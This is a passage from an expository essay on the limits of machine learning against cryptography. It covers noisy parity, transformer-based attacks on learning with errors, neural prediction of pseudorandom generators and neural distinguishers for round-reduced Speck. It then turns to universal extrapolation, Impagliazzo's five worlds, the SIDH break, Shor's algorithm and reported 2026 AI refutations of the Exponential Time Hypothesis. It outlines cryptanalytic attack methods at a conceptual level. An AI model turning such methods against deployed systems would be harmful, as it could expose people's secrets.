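- *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1
- *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third gives *s*₃ = 1. The second then gives *s*₂ = 0, and the first gives *s*₁ = 1, so the secret set contains the first and third positions. With 100 positions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, but slightly more than 100 random examples usually determine the right one. A laptop can solve the equations almost instantly.

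Now suppose that each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Solving the equations means adding many of them together, and the errors add up too. The sum of 50 such equations is correct with a probability of only about 0.500007, which is nearly useless.

One remedy is to pick 100 examples at random and hope that all their labels are correct. This works about once in 38,000 attempts, so the problem is still easy with 100 positions. With 1,000 positions, it would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. Better methods exist, but all the known ones take more than polynomial time. Most specialists believe that no efficient method exists, though no one has proved it.

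There is a proof that one large group of methods, which Kearns defined in 1993, cannot learn some functions efficiently. These methods have no access to individual examples. They can only request averages over the data, such as how often the label is 1 when the first two bits are equal, and each average has a small error.

Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. If a method can only ask for averages over examples, and each answer may be off by 0.001, then one question can distinguish at most a million parity functions from random labels. With 100 positions there are about 10³⁰ parity functions, so the method needs about 10²⁴ questions. This proof relies on no hardness assumption, and it holds even if all the labels are correct.

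### Training networks on parities

Programmers usually train a neural network by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the average error on a batch of examples, then adjust the weights to reduce that error. Because gradient descent uses averages over data, the theorem suggests that it should fail on parities.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah tested this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). They chose random parity functions and trained a network large enough to represent any of them. Training took longer as the number of positions grew, and at about 30 positions the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. Someone who solved the equations would need little more than 30 examples to find the function.

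Networks do better when the secret set is small. Boaz Barak and colleagues reported in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that many standard networks learn such parities, often after a long period of no apparent progress. The number of training steps grows roughly like the number of possible sets. With 50 positions, there are 19,600 sets of three but about 126 trillion sets of 25.

The theorem doesn't cover every form of gradient descent. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that training on one example at a time, with precise arithmetic and a specially designed network, can imitate any efficient learner, including one that solves the equations. Nobody trains networks this way in practice. Intermediate steps also help, as they do for the single neuron. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2023 that a network can learn parities if the training examples show partial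 results.

### Learning with errors

Learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is a version of the noisy parity problem that uses larger numbers. The secret is a list of *n* numbers, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a modulus *q*. Each example consists of a random list **a** and a number *b*, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in **a** and the secret, plus a small random error.

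For example, suppose *q* is 11, the secret is (1, 0, 1) and **a** is (5, 2, 7). The products add up to 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. If the error is 1, then *b* is 2.

Cryptographers use this problem because nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, even on a quantum computer. Kyber, which NIST standardised in 2024 for exchanging secret keys, relies on a structured version of it. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a machine learning task, since a network that predicts *b* from **a** better than chance must have learned something about the secret.

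*SALSA* (2022) was the first attack to use this idea. It trains a transformer to predict *b*, then uses the transformer's predictions to recover the secret. Suppose every number in the secret is 0 or 1. The attacker adds *q*/2 to the first number in **a** and compares the predictions before and after. The correct *b* moves by *q*/2, the largest possible change, if the first secret number is 1, and stays the same if it is 0. Repeating this for each position gives a guess at the whole secret, which the attacker checks against the original examples.

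The first version could find a secret only if it was a list of up to 128 entries with at most three of them nonzero. There are about 341,000 ways to place three ones in a list of 128, so trying every possibility would have been enough. It also needed millions of examples that share the same secret, more than an eavesdropper could realistically collect.

*SALSA PICANTE* (2023) needs only 4*n* examples, which it combines to make millions of new ones. It finds the combinations with lattice reduction, an older technique that looks for those in which the numbers in **a** are small. Combining examples also makes the errors larger. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) explains why smaller numbers help. If the sums seldom exceed the modulus, taking the remainder seldom changes them, and the problem is close to fitting a straight line.

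Niklas Nolte and colleagues found in 2024 that much of this success didn't require a transformer. Lattice reduction shrinks the later numbers in **a** but leaves the earlier ones as large as before. Their attack tries every possibility for the part of the secret that multiplies the large numbers and finds the rest by simple statistical methods.

Transformers could recover secrets with at most three nonzero entries in that difficult part. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit to eight by using more data and showing the transformer the same examples several times. In one setting, with four secrets that each had four such entries, the attack recovered none from 20 million examples, three from 400 million, and all four when the transformer saw the 400 million examples twice. With five such entries, it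 recovered only one secret in four.

This table shows the largest number of nonzero entries that each method recovered, for secrets made of zeros and ones:

| Length of secret | Modulus | Alfarano and colleagues | Earlier transformers | Nolte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 2¹² | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | about 2²⁰ | 70 | 33 | none reported |
| 512 | about 2²⁸ | 12 | none reported | 12 |
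| 512 | about 2⁴¹ | 75 | 63 | 60 |

The attacks work much better with a large modulus, which makes lattice reduction more effective. Kyber's is 3329, less than 2¹². Preparing the reduced data for these experiments took about 42 million processor hours, or almost 4,800 years on one processor.

In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested attacks using Kyber's own parameters but artificially simple secrets. Both the transformer attack and the attack by Nolte and colleagues succeeded in 28 to 36 hours when 9 to 11 of the secret's entries were nonzero. In the smallest version of Kyber, about 352 of a real secret's 512 entries are nonzero. A standard lattice attack recovered nothing in 1,100 hours, but the 750-gigabyte memory limit on all attacks ruled out the fastest known lattice methods.

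Some proposed systems for computing on encrypted data do use sparse secrets, because they make the calculations faster. Wenger and colleagues mention one whose secrets have 64 nonzero entries out of 16,384, but the largest secrets in these experiments had 1,024 entries in total. The attacks are therefore a reason to be careful about sparse secrets, but not yet a threat to Kyber.

An accidental result of the benchmark was that the same attacks recovered secrets with many more nonzero entries when a poor random number generator supplied the lists **a**.

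### Predicting random number generators

Many programs get their random numbers from a linear congruential generator. It multiplies the last number by *a*, adds *c*, and keeps the remainder after division by *m*. With *a* = 5, *c* = 3, *m* = 16 and a starting value of 1, it produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on.

These numbers alternate between odd and even, although they look irregular. Their remainders after division by 4 also repeat every four steps, as 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2. In general, if *m* is a power of two and the generator goes through all *m* values, the lowest *k* binary digits repeat every 2ᵏ steps.

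Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many such sequences and tested them on values of *a* and *c* that had not appeared in training. With *m* fixed at 2,048, a transformer with a single layer could predict the sequences. It copies the low digits from the number that came earlier by the largest available power of two, and computes the high digits from other earlier numbers. Its accuracy jumps each time the sequence length reaches a power of two.

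A two-layer transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy with modulus *m* = 2³² once it had seen enough of the sequence. The required length grows roughly as the fourth root of *m*. Moduli that the transformer had never seen required at least three layers, and Tao and colleagues succeeded only up to about 2¹⁶.

Cryptographers have been able to predict these generators since the 1980s, and they need far fewer numbers. In the example, the differences between successive numbers are 7, 3, −1 and −5. Each is *a* times the previous one, apart from multiples of *m*, so 7 × (−1) − 3² and 3 × (−5) − (−1)² must both be multiples of *m*. Both equal −16. Five outputs therefore suggest that *m* is 16, and *a* and *c* follow easily. The transformer, however, found a method from examples alone, without being given the formula.

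Permuted congruential generators hide this structure better. They run a linear congruential generator internally, but scramble each number by shifting and mixing its binary digits, then output only part of the result. NumPy, a widely used software library for scientific computing, uses one by default.

*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) starts with small pseudorandom number generators that have a 16-bit internal state and 8-bit outputs. After seeing 128 outputs, transformers trained on a single type of generator predicted the next output almost perfectly. One transformer trained on several types at once was over 90 per cent accurate after 512 outputs. For a simpler generator that revealed only the top bit of each number, accuracy was still 95 per cent after 256 bits.

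The largest version they predicted has a 22-bit state. Training from scratch made almost no progress once the state reached 20 bits, so they started from a transformer that had already learned a smaller generator. The number of outputs required for 90 per cent accuracy was about half the square root of *m*, or about 1,024 outputs for a 22-bit state.

NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state. If the same trend continued, a transformer would have to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs before it could predict the next one, which is too many to be practical. But the generator is not secure. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet, Florette Martinez and Julia Sauvage that recovers the internal state from only 64 outputs. The attack takes at most 20,000 processor hours and requires knowing the multiplier, which is public in NumPy's case.

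### Telling ciphertext from noise

A block cipher scrambles a short block of data under a secret key by applying a simple operation in repeated rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds, which are easier to break, to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

In *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning* (2019), Aron Gohr attacked a small cipher with 22 rounds, 32-bit blocks and a 64-bit key. He encrypted pairs of messages that always differed in the same bit, then trained a neural network on ten million examples to distinguish the encrypted pairs from random ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

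| Rounds | Accuracy of Gohr's network | Accuracy using only the difference between the two ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

The second method is a traditional one that Gohr used for comparison. His network was slightly better at every length, so it must have used information that the traditional method did not. He used the network to recover keys from an 11-round version about 250 times faster than earlier attacks.

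In 2021 Adrien Benamira and colleagues worked out that the network was using patterns in the rounds just before the last one. They then built a distinguisher without a neural network that was about as accurate. In 2022 Zhenzhen Bao and colleagues extended Gohr's type of attack to 13 rounds. Traditional attacks had already reached 14 rounds in 2014, although they were barely faster than trying every key. Nobody has used a neural network to break all 22 rounds.

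### Weak generators and cryptographic ones

| Target | Largest case that neural networks broke | Full version | Best attack without neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential generator | Modulus of 2³² | The same, or larger | A handful of outputs, for any modulus |
| Permuted congruential generator | 22-bit state | 128-bit state | 64 outputs, if the multiplier is known |
| Kyber | 9 to 11 nonzero entries in the secret | About 352 nonzero entries | No practical attack known |
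| Speck32/64 | 13 rounds | 22 rounds | More than 13 rounds, but hardly faster than trying every key |

When networks broke a generator or cipher, learning part of its structure already improved their predictions. A transformer that can predict only the lowest binary digit of a linear congruential generator's output can rule out half the possible numbers. After five rounds of Speck, some differences between ciphertexts are still much more common than others. Gradient descent can start from such a regularity and improve on it. Designers of cryptographic functions try to remove every such regularity, and no network in these experiments predicted a full-strength cryptographic function better than chance.

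That failure is only weak evidence that the functions are secure. Gradient descent also fails on parities with 30 positions, which a student could solve on paper, and on NumPy's random number generator, which mathematicians have broken. Our confidence in ciphers comes mainly from decades of failed attacks by people who studied their structure. An AI system could also reason about that structure, and the failure of a network trained on outputs doesn't show that such a system would fail too.

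## Would general-purpose prediction be feasible if cryptography were impossible?

If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that small circuits compute. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, proved that one-way functions are the only computational obstacle to predicting data from efficient random processes. They conclude that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not".

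### Universal extrapolation

A source here is an efficient program that reads a string of random bits, called its seed, and prints data. An observer sees the first part of the data but not the seed. To extrapolate the source, the observer must produce a random continuation with the same probabilities as the real one. If 70 per cent of the real continuations of a weather record begin with rain, about 70 per cent of the extrapolated ones should too. A forecaster can then estimate the chance of rain by running the extrapolator a few thousand times.

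Universal extrapolation is possible if every efficient source has an efficient extrapolator. Goldberg and colleagues give a precise condition for data that arrive in blocks *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. In slightly simpler notation, an extrapolator L must satisfy

Pr[ Δ(L(*x*₁...*x*ᵢ₋₁), D(*x*₁...*x*ᵢ₋₁)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the true distribution of block *i* given the earlier blocks, and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that L and D give to any event. Both the position *i* and the data are random. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the extrapolator's probabilities must be within one percentage point of the true ones at least 95 per cent of the time. If the source tosses fair coins, the extrapolator only has to give even odds.

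### Sampling a hidden seed

A source tosses three coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. It first prints 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1, and otherwise 0. It then prints 1 if at least one of *b* and *c* is 1, and otherwise 0. Finally, it prints *c*.

| Seed *abc* | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 011 |
| 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 000 |
| 101 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 |
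| 111 | 111 |

An observer who has seen 01 knows that the seed is 001, 010, 011 or 101, and these four are equally likely. Three of them print 1 next, so the chance of a 1 is three quarters. The observer can extrapolate without calculating this chance, by picking one of the four seeds at random and running the source from it.

Choosing at random matters because a program that always picked 010 would always predict 0 and be wrong three times in four.

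### Why inverting functions is enough

A source that uses 256 random bits has too many possible seeds to list. But the function that turns a seed into the first part of the output is efficient to compute. If one-way functions don't exist, some efficient algorithm can invert this function and find a seed that fits the output the observer has seen.

That algorithm might always return the same seed. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 how to get a nearly random one. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) notes that they only sketched the proof. One way is to give each seed a short label, using a randomly chosen hash function. The function that outputs the first part of the data together with the seed's label is also efficient, so an efficient algorithm inverts it too. We can therefore choose a label at random and use this algorithm to find a seed that has the label and fits the data.

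For the three-coin source, let the first bit of the label be 1 if *a* and *c* differ, and the second bit be *b*. The seeds 001, 010, 011 and 101 then have the labels 10, 01, 11 and 00, so a random label matches each seed with probability one quarter.

Usually some seeds share a label. Slightly longer labels make sharing rare, but many labels then belong to no seed, so the algorithm has to try several. The number of seeds that fit the data is also unknown, so the algorithm tries different label lengths, starting with the longest.

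### Why one-way functions prevent extrapolation

If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. The first thousand bits that such a generator produces from a 256-bit seed normally determine all the later ones, so an accurate extrapolator would have to predict the next bit correctly almost every time. But by Yao's theorem, no efficient algorithm can predict that bit noticeably better than chance, so none can extrapolate the generator's output.

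Impagliazzo and Levin also show that the average time universal extrapolation takes is polynomially related to the average time needed to invert the hardest one-way function. A faster method of inverting functions would therefore speed up prediction.

### Conditions

The theorem concerns the average case. An extrapolator may fail on data that the source rarely produces, because the algorithm that inverts functions has to work only on typical outputs.

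The theorem also applies only to efficient sources. A program that prints the winners of random positions in chess on an *n*-by-*n* board may need exponential time, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a way to extrapolate its output, even if one-way functions don't exist.

The extrapolator's probabilities are only approximate. Its running time grows at most polynomially as ε and δ shrink, but it can still grow quickly. If it grows with the sixth power of 1/ε, halving the error ε makes the extrapolator take 64 times as long.

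Finally, the best one-way function might be hard to invert at some input lengths and easy at others. Neither cryptography nor extrapolation would then work at every length. Impagliazzo and Levin explain that the equivalence holds separately for each range of lengths, so any level of technology allows exactly one of the two.

### Learning to impersonate someone

So far the observer has known the source's program but not its seed. *Learning to Impersonate* (2006), by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum, applies this idea to people who share a secret. Bob proves his identity to Alice by giving answers that depend on the secret. Eve wants to impersonate Bob, and she knows how he computes his answers but not the secret. Naor and Rothblum proved that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

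Eve watches Alice and Bob for a while, samples a secret that fits everything she has seen, and then answers as Bob would if that were his secret. If one-way functions exist, Bob can defeat her by using his secret as the key of a pseudorandom function and applying the function to a random number Alice sends him.

With unlimited computing time, Eve always succeeds eventually, because the secret contains a limited amount of information. Suppose the secret has 256 bits of entropy, and that in some rounds the probability Eve gives for Bob's answer differs by 0.1 on average from the probability someone with the secret would give. By a standard inequality, each answer in those rounds reveals on average at least about 0.029 bits (2 × 0.1²/ln 2) about the secret. All the answers together can't reveal more than 256 bits, so there can be at most about 8,900 such rounds.

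### When the program is unknown too

Forecasters seldom know the program that generated their data. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023), Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima handled this by combining universal extrapolation with Solomonoff induction. In effect, they treat the unknown program as part of the seed. The predictor randomly samples a program and its coin tosses from those that would print the observed data within a time limit, then keeps running the program to predict what comes next.

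A program of *s* bits is only one of 2ˢ, so the data it prints may be very unusual among the outputs of random programs. An algorithm that inverts functions only on typical outputs may fail on such data. Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor still works, but its running time is exponential in the data's computational depth, which is roughly how much longer the data's shortest description becomes when it must also be fast to run. For some programs, the depth is close to *s*.

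Goldberg and colleagues describe a newer result by the same two researchers that gives an efficient extrapolator for every efficient source. The result requires a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions. An efficient algorithm must be able to estimate, for every string, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Apart from a small error, the estimate must lie between the length of the shortest program of any kind and the length of the shortest fast program. The extrapolator treats most of the past data as background information and extrapolates only from a short recent stretch.

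Prediction can require a lot of data. With unlimited computing time, about *s*/(ε²δ) observations are enough. For a program of 1,000 bits and ε = δ = 0.1, this is a million observations, ignoring constant factors. The bound for the efficient method grows with *s*/(ε⁶δ⁵), which is 100 trillion even if each observation is a single bit. Better methods might need fewer observations.

*Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa, 2026) extends the theory to sources that emit quantum systems. Measuring a quantum system can disturb it, and earlier systems may be entangled with later ones, so the predictor can't simply read the past as it would a string of bits. The paper proves that, with unlimited computing time, about *s*/(ε²δ) rounds are still enough.

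They also proved that no efficient quantum algorithm can do this if one-way puzzles exist. In a one-way puzzle, an efficient quantum algorithm creates a problem together with its answer, but no efficient quantum algorithm can find a valid answer from the problem alone. It is an open question whether quantum prediction would be feasible if no such puzzles existed. Hiroka and colleagues proved that it would be, at least for typical sources, for a predictor that sees and forecasts only measurement results.

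### The shortest fast program

A predictor could also look for a short program that prints the data quickly, then predict whatever the program prints next. Liu and Pass proved that finding the length of the shortest fast program is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist.

One half of their proof uses a function that takes a length ℓ and a program, runs the program's first ℓ bits for a limited time, and outputs ℓ and the result. If we can invert this function, we can find the shortest program that prints a string *z* within the time limit. We try to find a program of length 1 that prints *z*, then one of length 2, and so on, until the inversion succeeds. So if finding the length of the shortest program is hard, inverting the function is hard too.

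The other half uses pseudorandom generators. A million bits from a generator with a 256-bit seed have a short program, made up of the generator and the seed. A million truly random bits almost certainly don't. An algorithm that could always find the length of the shortest fast program could therefore tell the two apart.

But an algorithm that is right for most random strings might be wrong for all the generator's outputs, because those outputs are a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass solve this by building a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves almost all the seed's entropy. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that an algorithm that rarely fails on random strings can't fail on too many of them.

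The length of the shortest program that outputs a given string is usually easy to estimate. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself, so guessing that the shortest program is as long as the string is nearly always close. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, efficient algorithms can't do much better than this guess. In that case, the algorithms can't reliably pick out the rare strings with hidden patterns, which a predictor needs to find.

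### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in, depending on which problems are hard. Nobody has ruled out any of them.

| World | What is true there | What a predictor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Find the simplest efficient rule that fits the data |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but all are easy on average | Extrapolate every efficient source, given enough data |
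| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Extrapolate efficient sources on typical data |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Predict some sources, but not all efficient ones |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | The same as in Minicrypt |

Impagliazzo expects that computers in Algorithmica could learn almost any task from examples of an expert's work, as long as a simple algorithm can do the task. They could also estimate the probability of complicated events from the known facts. A computer could imitate a person's behaviour so well that nobody could verify an identity over a network without a physical measurement.

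Heuristica seems almost as good for a predictor, but Impagliazzo points out that the time needed to solve a problem there may depend on how long it took to think of it. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking of it, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes an hour to think of and two hours to solve, the second takes three hours to reach and six to solve. The tenth takes 19,683 hours to reach, which is more than two years.

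Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds because many practical problems remain hard there and cryptography is also impossible. It would, however, be a good world for prediction. An AI system there might be unable to find the best delivery route through a large city, but it could learn to predict the route a courier takes if an efficient process generates that route and enough data is available.

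In Minicrypt, the courier and a colleague can coordinate unpredictable routes if they have met beforehand and share a key. In Cryptomania, they could agree on a key in a conversation even if the AI system heard every word.

### Randomness depends on the observer

A string can look random to one observer and predictable to another. In the 1960s Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence as random if it passes every computable test of randomness. No program can print such a sequence, so by this definition the output of a pseudorandom generator is never random. Cryptographers require only that the output pass every efficient test.

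Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how random data is for an observer with limited computing time. They consider all programs that can calculate the probability of any possible data, and generate data with those probabilities, within a time limit *T*. They then choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. Finzi and colleagues call it epiplexity, and it measures the structure the observer can learn. The second term is the average number of further bits needed to record the data X using the program's probabilities. They call it the time-bounded entropy, and it measures what the observer can't predict.

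Suppose the courier turns left or right at a junction on 500 mornings. If she decides by tossing a coin, a very short program can give each turn a probability of one half, and the record of her turns takes another 500 bits. If her habits depend on the weekday and the weather, a program of 100 bits might describe them and reduce the record to 300 bits. The total is then 400 bits, so the longer program is worth using.

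If she uses a pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed, her 500 turns have at most 256 bits of ordinary entropy. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for efficient observers, the time-bounded entropy of such output is almost as large as its length, which is 500 bits here. The epiplexity is close to a small constant, so such an observer can learn almost nothing from the record. Their theorem concerns long seeds and outputs, so the figures for this short record are only an illustration.

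The order of the data also matters to such an observer. If *f* is a one-way function, an observer who sees *x* first can compute *f*(*x*), but one who sees *f*(*x*) first will find *x* hard to predict. The total ordinary entropy is the same in both cases.

### Is a person a hard source?

If one-way functions exist, there is an efficient source that no efficient predictor can predict. It doesn't follow that any particular natural process, such as weather, markets or human behavior, is this hard to predict. The hard sources in the proof are pseudorandom generators and functions, which cryptographers design to hide every regularity.

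In 1995 Impagliazzo wrote that in Algorithmica, where P = NP, a computer could learn to recognise correct English from enough examples, without any special knowledge of grammar. Language models have since learned to write grammatical English from text, although most specialists believe that P ≠ NP and that one-way functions exist. Goldberg and colleagues explain that such successes are consistent with the hardness results, which concern algorithms that must learn every function small circuits can compute. Nobody has shown that practical learning systems can do that.

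The theorem also doesn't imply that people would be predictable if one-way functions didn't exist. Some of what a person does may depend on random events in the brain or on facts that nobody recorded. Forecasts would then be uncertain even with unlimited computing time.

There may also be too little data. The AI system has records of 500 rounds with forty stops each, or 20,000 observations. With ε = δ = 0.1, and again ignoring constant factors, the bound of *s*/(ε²δ) guarantees success only if the courier's behaviour can be described by a program of at most about 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text. But this bound is for a predictor that starts with no knowledge of its source. An AI system that has already studied thousands of other couriers only has to learn how this one differs from them, and that might take far fewer observations.

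## How far can the unproved hardness assumptions be trusted against a stronger solver?

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that any cipher with a short key is secure. Cryptographers trust these functions because capable people have attacked them for years and failed. That record is weaker evidence that the functions would resist a solver with better ideas. In the second half of 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several schemes and produced what looks like a disproof of a well-known hardness conjecture.

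### The collapse of SIDH

David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH in 2011 as a key-exchange scheme that would resist quantum computers. Two people start at the same public elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Each takes a secret walk through a huge network of related curves and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Working out a walk from its start and end seems very hard. But to compute a shared secret, each person also has to publish where the walk sends certain points of the first curve.

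In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those extra points to recover the walk, relying mainly on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before the scheme existed. NIST was evaluating a version of the scheme called SIKE at the time (Entrust, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026). The break took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Eleven years of failed attacks had been weak evidence that the scheme was secure, because nobody had tried Kani's theorem.

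The attack needs the extra points. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a walk given only its two ends, and newer schemes still rely on that problem being hard.

### Shor's algorithm

A problem can also be hard for one kind of machine and easy for another. In 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient way to factor numbers on a quantum computer, a machine that can hold many values at once in a superposition. With the toy RSA number 3233, his method works like this:

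1. Pick a number, such as 3, and consider the remainders of its powers after division by 3233. They begin 3, 9, 27, 81, 243, 729, 2187, 95 and repeat every 260 steps, so 3²⁶⁰ leaves the remainder 1.
2. Halve 260 to get 130. The power 3¹³⁰ leaves the remainder 794, so 794² leaves the remainder 1.
3. It follows that 794² − 1, which equals 793 × 795, is a multiple of 3233. Euclid's algorithm finds that 793 shares the factor 61 with 3233, and that 795 shares the factor 53.

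Some starting numbers, including 2, give no factor, and we then have to pick another.

An ordinary computer can do steps 2 and 3 quickly. But for a real key, the number of steps before the remainders repeat can have hundreds of digits, and no known method finds it efficiently on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a huge range of powers in superposition, then uses interference between them to find how often they repeat. Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone qubits, the quantum version of bits, could factor a 2,048-bit number in under a week, but no one has built such a machine.

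Quantum computers help much less against ciphers and hash functions. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that they can search *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, which reduces a search through 2²⁵⁶ inputs to about 2¹²⁸ steps. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do better if it only uses the function to test candidates. To beat that limit, an attacker has to find a weakness in the function.

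### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT asks whether *n* on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule mentions at most three switches, as in "4 on, or 7 off, or 9 on". The problem is NP-complete. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, but the exponent was still proportional to *n*.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states it as follows: there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables requires time 2ᶜⁿ. If it holds, doubling the number of variables roughly squares the time needed for the hardest cases. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which excludes only polynomial-time algorithms.

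On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved ETH, and Anthropic announced its own disproof a few hours later. Both models had reached their results on 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Both algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)).

The exponent is *n* multiplied by log log *n* / √log *n*, up to a constant factor. That fraction shrinks towards zero, which contradicts ETH, but it shrinks very slowly. The fraction is about 0.74 for a thousand switches, 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰ switches and 0.16 for 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

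### How OpenAI's algorithm works

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the algorithm's main idea with school algebra. The algorithm counts the settings that obey every rule. For each setting, a rule scores 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying a setting's scores gives 1 if it obeys every rule and 0 otherwise, so adding up these products for all settings gives the count.

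If 100 switches split into two groups of 50, with no rule linking the groups, we could count each group's good settings and multiply the results. That would take 2 × 2⁵⁰ attempts instead of 2¹⁰⁰. In hard cases the rules link all the switches together, so the algorithm replaces some of the switches in the rules with mixtures of switches that depend on a number *T*. At *T* = 0 the rules are unchanged, but at certain other values the switches split into separate groups.

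Dias and Lima give an example with three switches. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. The count goes as follows:

1. Both rules mention switch 2, so the problem doesn't split. In the second rule only, replace switch 2 by (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3.
2. At *T* = 1 the second rule becomes "switch 3 or switch 3". Switches 1 and 2 now form one team with three good settings, and switch 3 forms another with one. The total is 3 × 1 = 3.
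3. The total is a straight line as *T* varies, and its slope at *T* = 1 is −2.
4. Following the line back to *T* = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the number of good settings for the original rules.

In larger problems the total is a more complicated polynomial, so the algorithm needs more values of *T* and more information about how the total changes near each one. Some links between teams also remain. The algorithm handles them by using a few summaries of each team, such as how many of its switches are on, and trying every combination of summaries. Smaller teams are quicker to count but require more summaries. Most of the proof shows how to keep the total running time well below 2ⁿ. OpenAI proves its best bound by a different method, in an appendix.

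### How large must a problem be?

The O in the exponent hides a constant, and the algorithm's usefulness depends on how large that constant is. Dias and Lima calculate that if it were 2, OpenAI's general bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10³² switches. With a constant of 3, the threshold would be about 10¹²⁶, and with 10 it would be about 10³⁵¹⁷.

They also calculated the constants in OpenAI's appendix for problems with a limited number of rules per switch. The guaranteed running time is shorter than that of exhaustive search only when the number of switches and rules is so large that writing that number in binary takes more than a billion digits. Nobody could ever write down a problem of that size.

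Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even with his improvements it would not overtake the best older methods for general 3-SAT until about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables (the switches in our example). He also proves, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

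OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, so the limit of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ doesn't apply to it, though Majdoddin estimates that its present version would become useful even later than Anthropic's. His paper is a preprint, and Claude models helped produce its proofs and text. The limit covers only one way of building algorithms, so a different approach to 3-SAT might become useful much sooner.

### The hypothesis that survives

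Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, suggest returning to a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time O(2^(*n*^(1 − ε))). An algorithm that took 2^(*n*^0.99) steps would refute it. The new algorithms don't refute it, because their exponent eventually exceeds *n* raised to any fixed power below 1.

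Hundreds of results about other problems assumed ETH, and many still hold in a slightly weaker form. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm can find the shortest tour through *n* points on a flat map in time 2^(o(√*n*)), where the exponent grows more slowly than √*n*. The older hypothesis still rules out a running time of 2^(*n*^0.49). So the courier's route problem remains hard in general, even if she uses straight-line distances.

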